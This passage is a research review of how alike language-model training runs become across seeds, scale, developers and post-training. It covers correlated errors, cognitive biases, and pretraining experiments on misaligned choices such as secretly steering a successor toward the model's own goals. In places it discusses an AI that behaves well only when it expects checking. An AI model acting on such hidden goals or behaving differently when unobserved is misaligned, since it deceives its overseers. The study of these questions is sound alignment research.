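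## 2025–2026: Whether size, data and capability make models more alike

Late in training, the larger Pythia runs drew closer together, and there is a general argument that runs should become more alike as models improve. In any context, real text has some distribution P over next tokens. A model that predicts the distribution p has an expected loss of

H(P) + KL(P ‖ p)

Here H(P) is the entropy of P, the part of the loss that no model can remove. The loss reaches its minimum only when the KL divergence is zero, that is, when p equals P. Two runs that reached this minimum would therefore make identical predictions, whatever their seeds.

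Runs that fit the text almost perfectly must also make similar predictions. If each run's average loss is ε nats above the text's entropy, Pinsker's inequality implies that the probabilities two runs give to any set of next tokens differ by at most √(2ε) on average. This limit is 0.2 when ε = 0.02, but it reaches 1 when ε = 0.5, which allows any difference at all.

Small models are too far from a perfect fit for this limit to help. *Pre-training under infinite compute* fitted curves to the losses of models trained on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens of web text and extrapolated them to unlimited data. For three ways of training, the curves leveled off between 1.89 and 1.96 nats, which is consistent with all three approaching the entropy of text. A well-tuned model with 300 million weights, trained on 200 million tokens, had a loss of 3.57 nats, about 1.6 nats higher.

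Two models that fit the text almost perfectly can still behave differently in contexts that are rare or absent in it, because the average loss weights each context by how often it occurs. Suppose a situation accounts for one position in a billion, and one run gives the appropriate continuation a probability of 90% while another gives it 10%. Their average losses then differ by about two billionths of a nat. A situation that never occurs in the text adds nothing to the loss, so even two models with a perfect fit could respond to it in opposite ways.

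Better models should therefore agree more on ordinary text, but this is little evidence of how they behave in rare or new situations. Experiments are needed to measure how quickly runs become more alike on ordinary text.

### What averaging shows about two runs

*Pre-training under infinite compute* includes a small seed experiment with 300M-parameter models trained on the same 200 million tokens. Across five runs per condition, the spread in loss was 0.0082 nats when both the starting weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the data order changed. Five runs are too few to tell which source matters more. Each spread was only about 0.2% of the loss, so the runs were nearly identical by this measure.

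The reduction in loss from averaging the runs' predictions shows how much they differ. Suppose one run gives the correct next word a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. Their losses are 0.223 and 1.609 nats, with a mean of 0.916. The averaged prediction gives the word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.693. If both runs had predicted 0.5, averaging would not have reduced the loss.

The researchers averaged logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the runs' probabilities for each token and rescaling the means to add up to 1. With only two possible words, the example still comes out at 0.5, because both geometric means are 0.4. With three words, the result can differ from the ordinary average. If the runs predict (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), and the first word is correct, it gets 0.52 instead of 0.5.

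This way of averaging makes the gain easy to interpret. If Z is the sum of the geometric means before rescaling, then

mean loss of the runs − loss of the averaged prediction = −log Z

In the two-word example, Z is 0.8 and the gain is 0.223 nats. Z does not depend on which word comes next, so the gain measures only how far apart the predictions are, and it is zero only when they are identical.

#### Gains from averaging eight runs

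For most of their averaging experiments, the researchers trained each run with twice as many passes over the text and half the weight decay of the best single run. One 300M run trained this way had a loss of 3.71, and eight averaged together had a loss of 3.32. That 0.39-nat drop is nearly 50 times the spread in loss between seeds, although the researchers measured that spread with the best single run's settings. Runs can therefore have almost the same total loss while making very different predictions.

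The loss fell toward an estimated limit of 3.27 as the researchers added runs, and the gap to that limit shrank roughly in proportion to 1/K for K runs. By that rule, two runs would have a loss of about 3.49, which is 0.22 nats lower than a single run's. An average pair of runs was thus about as far apart as the two in the example, which gave the correct word probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

The paper suggests an explanation from earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li. If several features of the data are each good enough for most predictions, a single run tends to learn only one of them, and different runs learn different ones. The runs may also learn much the same things, with each adding its own noise from memorizing a small dataset. Averaging would reduce the loss in both cases, so the gain shows that the runs differ but not whether they learned different features.

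Training settings also affect how much runs differ. Averaging runs trained with the settings that are best for a single model lowered the loss from 3.57 to an estimated limit of 3.34, a gain of 0.23 nats. With more passes over the data and less weight decay, the gain was 0.44 nats. Repeating scarce text more often, with less weight decay to limit memorization, seems to make runs differ more. Both settings changed together, so their separate effects are unknown.

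### Larger models trained on the same small dataset

The researchers also averaged five runs at each of four model sizes, all trained on the same 200 million tokens. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of science and everyday reasoning questions.

| Model size | One run | Five runs averaged | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 56.2% | 59.4% | 3.2 |
| 300M | 58.5% | 63.0% | 4.5 |
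| 600M | 59.1% | 63.5% | 4.4 |
| 1.4B | 58.9% | 64.4% | 5.5 |

Each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the table does not establish that the gain grows with size. But it gives no sign that larger models become more alike. Accuracy is a less direct measure than loss, since a change in probabilities affects accuracy only when it changes an answer.

The Pythia runs showed the opposite trend, possibly because they used more text for their size. A 410M Pythia model saw about 730 tokens per weight, while in this experiment the number of unique training tokens per weight fell from 1.3 in the smallest models to 0.14 in the largest. Extra weights may help runs converge if there is enough text to determine how to use them. Otherwise, they may leave more ways to fit the same text. No experiment has tested this explanation by varying both model size and the amount of text with the same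 training recipe.

The paper's extrapolations suggest that runs trained with these settings would remain clearly different however large the models became. For 200 million tokens, the best single model of unlimited size would have a loss of 3.43 nats, and an average of infinitely many models of unlimited size would reach 3.17. No model in that average could do better than 3.43 on its own, so averaging would gain at least 0.26 nats, which is possible only if the models' predictions differ.

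Training on more text should make runs more alike. For runs tuned to do well on their own, the same gap of 0.26 is an upper limit on the gain from averaging, because no average of runs does better than 3.17. If the fitted curves share the same final level, the gap shrinks by about 40% with each tenfold increase in data, so these runs would have to converge eventually, but slowly.

That forecast is based on an eightfold range of data, and the researchers advise treating the extrapolated limits as rough estimates. The final levels they fitted also differ by up to 0.07 nats. At 20 trillion tokens, the predicted gap is only about 0.02 nats, much smaller than that uncertainty.

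Whether future models become more alike depends partly on the supply of text. The paper cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year while web text grows by 3%. If developers respond by training larger models on repeated data, their training would more closely resemble this experiment, where greater size did not make runs more alike.

### Models from different developers

Researchers cannot afford to pretrain a leading model many times, but they can compare the many existing models from different developers to see whether the more capable ones make more similar mistakes.

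#### Similarity and accuracy

Goel and colleagues designed a measure for this called CAPA, which stands for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It compares the full probabilities that two models give to the options of a question. Observed agreement is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities:

observed = average over questions of Σᵢ p₁(i) · p₂(i)

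Chance agreement comes from two imaginary models that give the correct option the same average probabilities, a₁ and a₂, but spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. For questions with n options,

expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

CAPA is then (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), the same form as kappa. If two models answer with complete confidence, each gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right, and they give the same answer on 79, their observed agreement is 0.79. Their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653, so their CAPA is 0.39. When models are less confident, CAPA does not measure the distance between their predictions. For example, two identical models that always split their probability evenly between two options have a CAPA of 0.

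Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on two broad collections of hard questions, and the trend held within individual subjects. Other measures of similarity showed the same trend, so the way CAPA treats confidence does not explain it.

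Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if wrong answers were chosen at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, whose questions usually have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

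Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate what predicts this agreement. On the 71-model leaderboard, two models from different companies were predicted to agree on 52% of their joint errors if both were one standard deviation below average accuracy, and on 74% if both were one standard deviation above. Coming from the same company added only about 2 points. On the larger leaderboard, predicted agreement rose from 39% to 45% over the same accuracy range, and sharing a company and sharing an architecture each added 7 to 8 points.

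Some of this agreement may come from undisclosed links between models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models, but agreement this close is hard to explain unless one is based on the other or both are based on a third.

#### Wrong answer keys

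Errors in a test's answer key could also make accurate models look more alike than they are. Suppose 3 of 100 four-option questions have the wrong option marked as correct, and models otherwise err independently. Two models that know the true answer half of the time would choose the same option on 34% of the questions that the test counts as wrong for both. Two models that know it 90% of the time would do so on 73% of such questions, because most of their joint "errors" would be correct answers to the faulty questions. CAPA would also rise, from 0.01 to 0.19.

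The 3% is invented, and real leaderboards may have fewer or more such questions. But the example shows that similarity can rise with accuracy even if the models' real mistakes remain unrelated. Similarity could also rise with accuracy if most questions that strong models still miss have one especially plausible wrong answer. Goel and colleagues found only slightly greater similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a major cause of the trend. Jo and colleagues, who studied the overall level of agreement, attributed much more of it to difficulty.

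#### Evidence from 2026

Studies of newer models often find high correlations between their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared models used to judge which of two responses is better. On one test, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a weaker open-weight one was only 0.07. On a second test, Gemini judges' errors were hardly more correlated with one another than open-weight judges' errors were, so such differences depend on the task.

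*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.771. Removing questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training raised the correlation to 0.781.

Those figures exaggerate how much the models share. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Every model's error on a question contains the same outcome, so errors correlate even when forecasts do not. Suppose half the answers are yes, and two forecasters independently choose numbers at random with a standard deviation of 0.25. The variance of each error is 0.25 + 0.0625, and the 0.25 comes from the shared outcome, so the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The three models were more accurate than random forecasters, so the right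 baseline for them is below 0.8 but above zero.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a baseline that partly addresses this problem. For each pair among 38 models, they estimated from the other 36 how often two wrong answers to a question coincide. This accounts for tempting wrong options and, to some extent, for wrong answer keys, but not fully for difficulty, because the chance that both models are wrong comes from their overall error rates. Average agreement remained above this baseline.

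They also tested whether the models' ordinary writing predicts shared failures. Each model answered 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. They measured how alike two models' answers were by how much space compressing them together saved, since texts that share more patterns save more. After removing the effect of how often each character occurs, they compared this similarity with the models' errors on ten separate tests. Pairs that wrote less alike tended to share fewer failures, with an average rank correlation of −0.216 (95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning.

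The association was negative on all ten tests, but it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks. The study is observational, so it does not show that choosing models with different writing would make a group more reliable. The method needs only text, and researchers could apply it to repeated runs of one recipe.

Averages over pairs of models can also hide the rare questions that every model gets wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models all failed on 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in another. The average correlation between pairs predicted far fewer such cases, even when the group included only one model per company. These joint failures matter more than the average for anyone using several AI systems to check another.

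### What developers' models can show about seeds

Models from different companies differ in recipe as well as seed, so two runs of one recipe, which differ only in seed, can reasonably be expected to agree at least as much. If they do, the agreement between different companies' models is a lower bound on the agreement between seeds, and this bound rises with capability.

The minimum can rise without runs of the same recipe becoming more alike. Suppose models from different companies disagree on 50 of 100 questions at one level of capability and on 30 at a higher level, while two runs of one recipe disagree on 20 at both levels. Agreement between the companies' models would then have risen only because their recipes became more similar.

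Developers' recipes have probably become more similar. Spiro lists overlapping web text, similar post-training and similar architectures as possible causes of correlated errors, without separating their effects. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit by Kuai and colleagues that also points to distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers to limit such effects, but one developer can still train on the outputs of another's model. They also found a stronger trend in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that post-training contributes. Two runs of the same recipe already share all of these, so greater similarity between recipes cannot make them more alike.

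The minimum can also fail for a particular recipe. In the small experiments where only some runs learned a rule, two runs of the same recipe could disagree almost completely. Two models from different companies would agree more than that if both recipes reliably produced the same rule. Comparisons across companies therefore support a general expectation about agreement on benchmark questions, but they cannot replace repeating a run, especially for behavior the benchmarks don't cover.

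### Which factors researchers have varied with seeds

Capable models usually have more weights, more text, more varied text and longer training than weaker ones. Leaderboard comparisons mix all of these with changes in post-training. Experiments with several seeds separate them a little better:

| Factor | Where researchers varied it with several seeds | Result | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
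| Model size | Pythia, 14M to 410M | Larger runs drew closer | Text per weight |
| Model size | *Pre-training under infinite compute*, 150M to 1.4B | Gains from averaging did not shrink | Text per weight, training settings |
| Amount of text | *Pre-training under infinite compute*, 200M to 1.6B tokens | Fitted curves suggest slow convergence | Number of passes, weight decay |
| Data diversity | Small artificial languages | Some mixtures split the runs, while more varied structures brought agreement | Little, but the tasks were very simple |
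| Training length | Checkpoints of the Pythia runs | Runs moved apart, then larger ones drew closer | Amount of text, learning rate |

In ordinary pretraining, a model sees most of its text once, so longer training also means more text. Repeating a fixed dataset adds training steps without adding new text. The closest test doubled the number of passes over the same 200 million tokens and produced runs that were further apart, but it also halved the weight decay. New text may therefore explain more of the convergence of the larger Pythia runs than additional steps do, though the falling learning rate is another possible cause.

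Data diversity is the least studied factor in models trained on real text. The DataDecide runs cover 25 data recipes, so comparing their answers would show whether some recipes produce more agreement than others, without new pretraining. The recipes also differ in quality and subject matter, so a difference in agreement might not be due to diversity.

Researchers could separate the effects of model size and amount of training text with fairly little compute. They could train models with 400 million and 1.6 billion weights on 20 billion and 80 billion tokens, with five seeds for each of the four combinations and a learning rate that falls to zero in every run. The 20 runs would take about 6 × 10²¹ operations, a fifteenth of what the ten 7B runs took. Two of the combinations have 50 tokens per weight, so comparing them would show whether larger models agree more when the amount of text grows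 in proportion to size.

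## 2025–2026: Whether differences between runs survive post-training

Most of the runs compared so far were base models, or base models fine-tuned on a single task, whereas people mostly use assistants. Identical post-training might make two runs of the same recipe more similar, since it trains both toward the same example answers. It might also preserve their differences, or reveal differences that were not visible in the base models.

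### Exchanging the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky tested whether an assistant gets its cognitive biases from its base model or from later training. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from rational choice, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". The researchers used two base models, OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI and T5-11B from Google. Each already had a published assistant version, trained on a dataset of example requests and answers. OLMo's was trained on Tulu-2 and T5's on Flan. The researchers fine-tuned each base model on each dataset separately, with three seeds for each of the four combinations.

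They then tested the twelve models for 32 biases. Most of the tests compare a neutral question with a version that contains a nudge. To test for anchoring, for example, the neutral question is what share of a resource to allocate to some purpose. The other version first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. If a₁ is the answer to the neutral question and a₂ the answer to the nudged one, the score is

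k · (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the bias usually seen in people. A model that raises its answer from 40% to 50% after reading the number 74 scores 0.2. A score of zero means that the nudge had no effect.

#### Variation across fine-tuning seeds

The fine-tuning seed alone changed these scores considerably. Averaged over the 32 biases, the spread between seeds was 0.08 to 0.13 across the four combinations. The biases themselves were no larger, averaging 0.07 to 0.11 in size. The three T5 models trained on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for favoring members of one's own group, although all three scored 51% on MMLU.

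Itzhak and colleagues call this variability moderate, which is fair on a scale from −1 to 1, but one fine-tuned copy's biases still predict another's poorly. Averaging over the three seeds helped somewhat, and the averages correlated with the published assistants' scores at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

#### Base model or instruction data

The researchers compared whole patterns of bias by treating each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measuring the distances between points. On average, models with the same base model were 11% closer together than models with different base models, while models with the same instruction data were 4% closer than models with different instruction data. On a measure of grouping where 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. Only grouping by base model was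 significantly better than random grouping.

The base model therefore matters more than the instruction data, as the paper concludes. But both effects are small, so most of the distance between two models must have other causes, including the fine-tuning seed.

The effect was clearest for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The table gives the scores on logically valid arguments.

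| Base model | Before fine-tuning | Three seeds on Tulu-2 | Three seeds on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.04 | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 |
| T5 | −0.03 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 |

The two base models had nearly the same score before fine-tuning. Afterwards, every OLMo model scored below zero and every T5 model scored above zero, regardless of the fine-tuning dataset. This difference in bias is not typical, because the researchers chose the two base models partly because their published assistants had opposite scores. Still, it shows that identical training can produce different scores in models that started with similar ones. Yang and Park similarly found that small models with nearly equal pretraining losses generalized differently after fine-tuning.

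Two shortcuts in the experiment may have exaggerated the base model's influence. To reduce computation, the researchers trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. However, they found the same grouping in six versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had fine-tuned in full.

A more serious limitation is that OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and pretraining data as well as seed, and Llama and Mistral come from different companies. The experiment shows that differences between recipes can survive the same fine-tuning, but the pretraining seed may have contributed nothing to them. Isolating the seed's effect would require pretraining with the same recipe at least twice, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive.

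Pretraining runs that share a data recipe still differ in their refusals after the same post-training. Across 150 post-trained DataDecide models, Chang and colleagues found that refusal rates correlate at 0.984 between copies of the same pretraining run, 0.811 between different runs of the same data recipe, and 0.779 between runs of different recipes.

### Changing the pretraining data on purpose

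Two experiments from 2026 pretrained base models on different data and then applied the same post-training. Both show how much of a deliberately created difference between models remains after post-training, though neither was designed to study seeds.

#### Stories about AI systems

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model behaves worse if its training text describes AI systems behaving badly. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on similar text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, about 1% of the text was invented documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. The AI systems misbehave in one model's documents and behave well in the other's.

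The models then chose between two actions in 2,671 scenarios. In one, a model designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the model's own. All four models next went through the same post-training, first imitating 2.15 million example conversations and then learning from pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

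| Pretraining text | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| AI discussion removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |

Post-training narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest rates from 42 points to 22. The well-behaved examples also helped in 1,503 other scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents. In those scenarios, the rate after post-training was 9.6% with the well-behaved examples and 29.2% with ordinary text.

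However, the order of the models changed, and the one trained on documents about misbehaving AI went from the highest rate to the second lowest. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. When they added such documents only in roughly the last tenth of base training, the final rate was 44.6%, well above the rate for ordinary text. Either the timing matters a great deal or the low rate was peculiar to one run.

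The base models also differed on tests of traits such as narcissism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of these differences. The differences in the table may have survived because the safety examples used in post-training dealt mainly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous or toxic content, while the scenarios in the table were about deception and seeking power. Examples closer to those scenarios might have removed more of the differences there too.

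#### Comments from a constitution

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added the desired conduct to the pretraining text by inserting a short first-person comment in about a tenth of the documents. Each comment judged the preceding text by a written constitution of 35 articles. They trained models with three billion weights on 500 billion tokens. One model's training text included the comments throughout pretraining, another's included them only in the final stage, and a plain model's never did. Post-training then used 300,000 conversations with answers that followed the same constitution.

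The researchers tested the models on two-choice dilemmas about AI conduct that the training had not targeted. The model trained with comments from the start chose the risky action about 18 points less often than the plain model, but adding comments late did not help. In a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, early comments reduced risky choices by only about 2 points.

The benefit also depended on post-training, since it appeared on these dilemmas only when the answers in the conversations followed the constitution. When the researchers used the same requests with their original answers, the early comments gave the model no clear advantage. Whether two base models behave differently after post-training can therefore depend on the kind of post-training used.

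Minder and colleagues also tested whether specific content from pretraining carried through to the finished assistant. They removed every post-training conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution, then prompted the assistant with requests to which that article applied. Across the five articles tested, the model with early comments cited the missing article 21% as often as it did after the full post-training, while the plain model never cited it. Since post-training no longer contained these citations, the model with early comments must have learned them in pretraining.

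Its lead on the dilemmas also survived later training on 60,000 chemistry examples, although every model got worse. Resistance to harmful requests was less durable. On one test, the share of such requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and the early comments gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples restored resistance in all the models.

### One pretraining run per condition

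These two experiments used a single pretraining run for each main condition. Tice and colleagues say they could not afford more seeds because training one model cost about $35,000. Their error bars show how much the results varied across eight ways of presenting the questions, not across runs. Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that their results are for one seed. Neither experiment can therefore show how much two models trained on identical data would have differed.

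Differences between seeds matter less when the effect is large. The well-behaved documents lowered the base model's rate by 35.5 points, and adding documents about misbehaving AI raised it by 6. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of individual runs across seeds. For the 35.5-point drop to be only two standard deviations, the standard deviation across seeds would have to be about 12.6 points. For the 6-point rise, it would have to be only 2.2. Nobody has measured it on these scenarios, but seed variation probably doesn't explain the drop and could explain the rise.

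Tice and colleagues also trained a second model from scratch on documents about well-behaved AI, with other AI discussion removed. Its rate was 4.2% as a base model and 15.6% after post-training, so the two separate pretraining runs agreed in direction. They did not repeat the run that used documents about misbehaving AI throughout, so its low rate after post-training has not been replicated.

The scores of the two models trained on text about well-behaved AI may also indicate how much runs can vary. After post-training, the first scored 74% on the easier set of ARC science questions and the second 84%. For the models without added documents, removing AI discussion changed the score by only 2 points. The 10-point gap could come from the seed, or from an interaction between the filtering and the added text.

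Tice and colleagues cite the studies by van der Wal and Michaelov as evidence that training is surprisingly stable across seeds. This is only weak reassurance, because the Pythia runs with similar accuracy still often chose different answers and varied in their bias scores.

The five 3B models that Minder and colleagues report on come from only three full pretraining runs, because two of the models continued from checkpoints of other runs. Two models had comments from the start, and both ranked truthfulness and justice above all other values. They share most of their training, so their agreement is not an independent replication. All the runs used the same document order. This removes one source of random variation but may hardly reduce the total, since in earlier experiments changing only the starting weights produced nearly the full spread.

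The claim that the benefit grows with scale is less certain than the benefit itself. It is based on an 18-point difference and a 2-point difference, each between two single runs. If each run's score had a standard deviation of 4 points across seeds, the growth in the benefit would have a standard deviation of 8 points, and the observed growth of 16 points would be only two standard deviations from zero. Model size and the amount of text also changed together, so even several seeds could not show which one caused the growth.

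### Answers, dispositions and goals

Two assistants give similar answers if they respond alike to the same questions. They have similar dispositions if they tend to act alike across a class of situations, even if they differ in individual cases. Similarly, two runs can reach the same benchmark score with different answers.

A goal is an outcome a system tries to bring about by whatever actions serve it. In one dilemma from the constitution experiment, an AI discovers fabricated results in a drug trial. It might report them because it wants people to know the truth, or because it expects someone to check. Both motives lead to the same answer here and would produce the same disposition in every test where checking seems likely, but they could lead to different actions when checking seems unlikely.

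The experiments on cognitive biases and pretraining data mainly measured dispositions, using bias scores and rates of misaligned choices that average over many questions. None of the three papers' main results shows how often two models chose the same action on the same question. Itzhak and colleagues came closest to measuring this in a second comparison, which used scores on 6,000 separate scenarios. In that comparison, models were 7% closer together if they shared a base model and 3% closer if they shared instruction data.

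Minder and colleagues rank "values" with a method like chess ratings, treating each dilemma as a match won by the value behind the chosen action. The ranking summarizes a model's choices, and models with different goals could have the same ranking. Most of these tests also measure choices in short hypothetical situations. Tice and colleagues write that their measures "reflect propensities rather than execution", because their models lack the abilities needed for long tasks with tools.

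Some dispositions can be detected inside a model very early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, had OLMo-3-7B write passages that showed a trait, such as malice or flattery, and passages that showed its opposite. They subtracted the model's average internal activity for the opposite passages from its average for the trait passages to get a direction. Adding this direction to the model's activity strengthened the trait in its text. Such directions first appeared after about 0.22% of training, though humor barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Early directions still strengthened traits in the finished assistant, though they only loosely resembled the final ones (a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction).

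Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly adjusts the strength of traits formed in pretraining. Their method shows that a model can express a trait when researchers push it, but does not measure how often the model does so on its own. They repeated the work on Apertus-8B, which has a different recipe, so the results do not show whether two runs of the same recipe acquire equally strong traits.

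None of these experiments measured goals, and better multiple-choice tests would not be enough to measure them. Two runs could match on every bias score, refusal rate and value ranking even if only one had the intended goal, which was Hubinger's worry in 2022. Telling them apart would require several runs of a model that can pursue a goal over many steps, tested in situations where the possible goals call for different actions.
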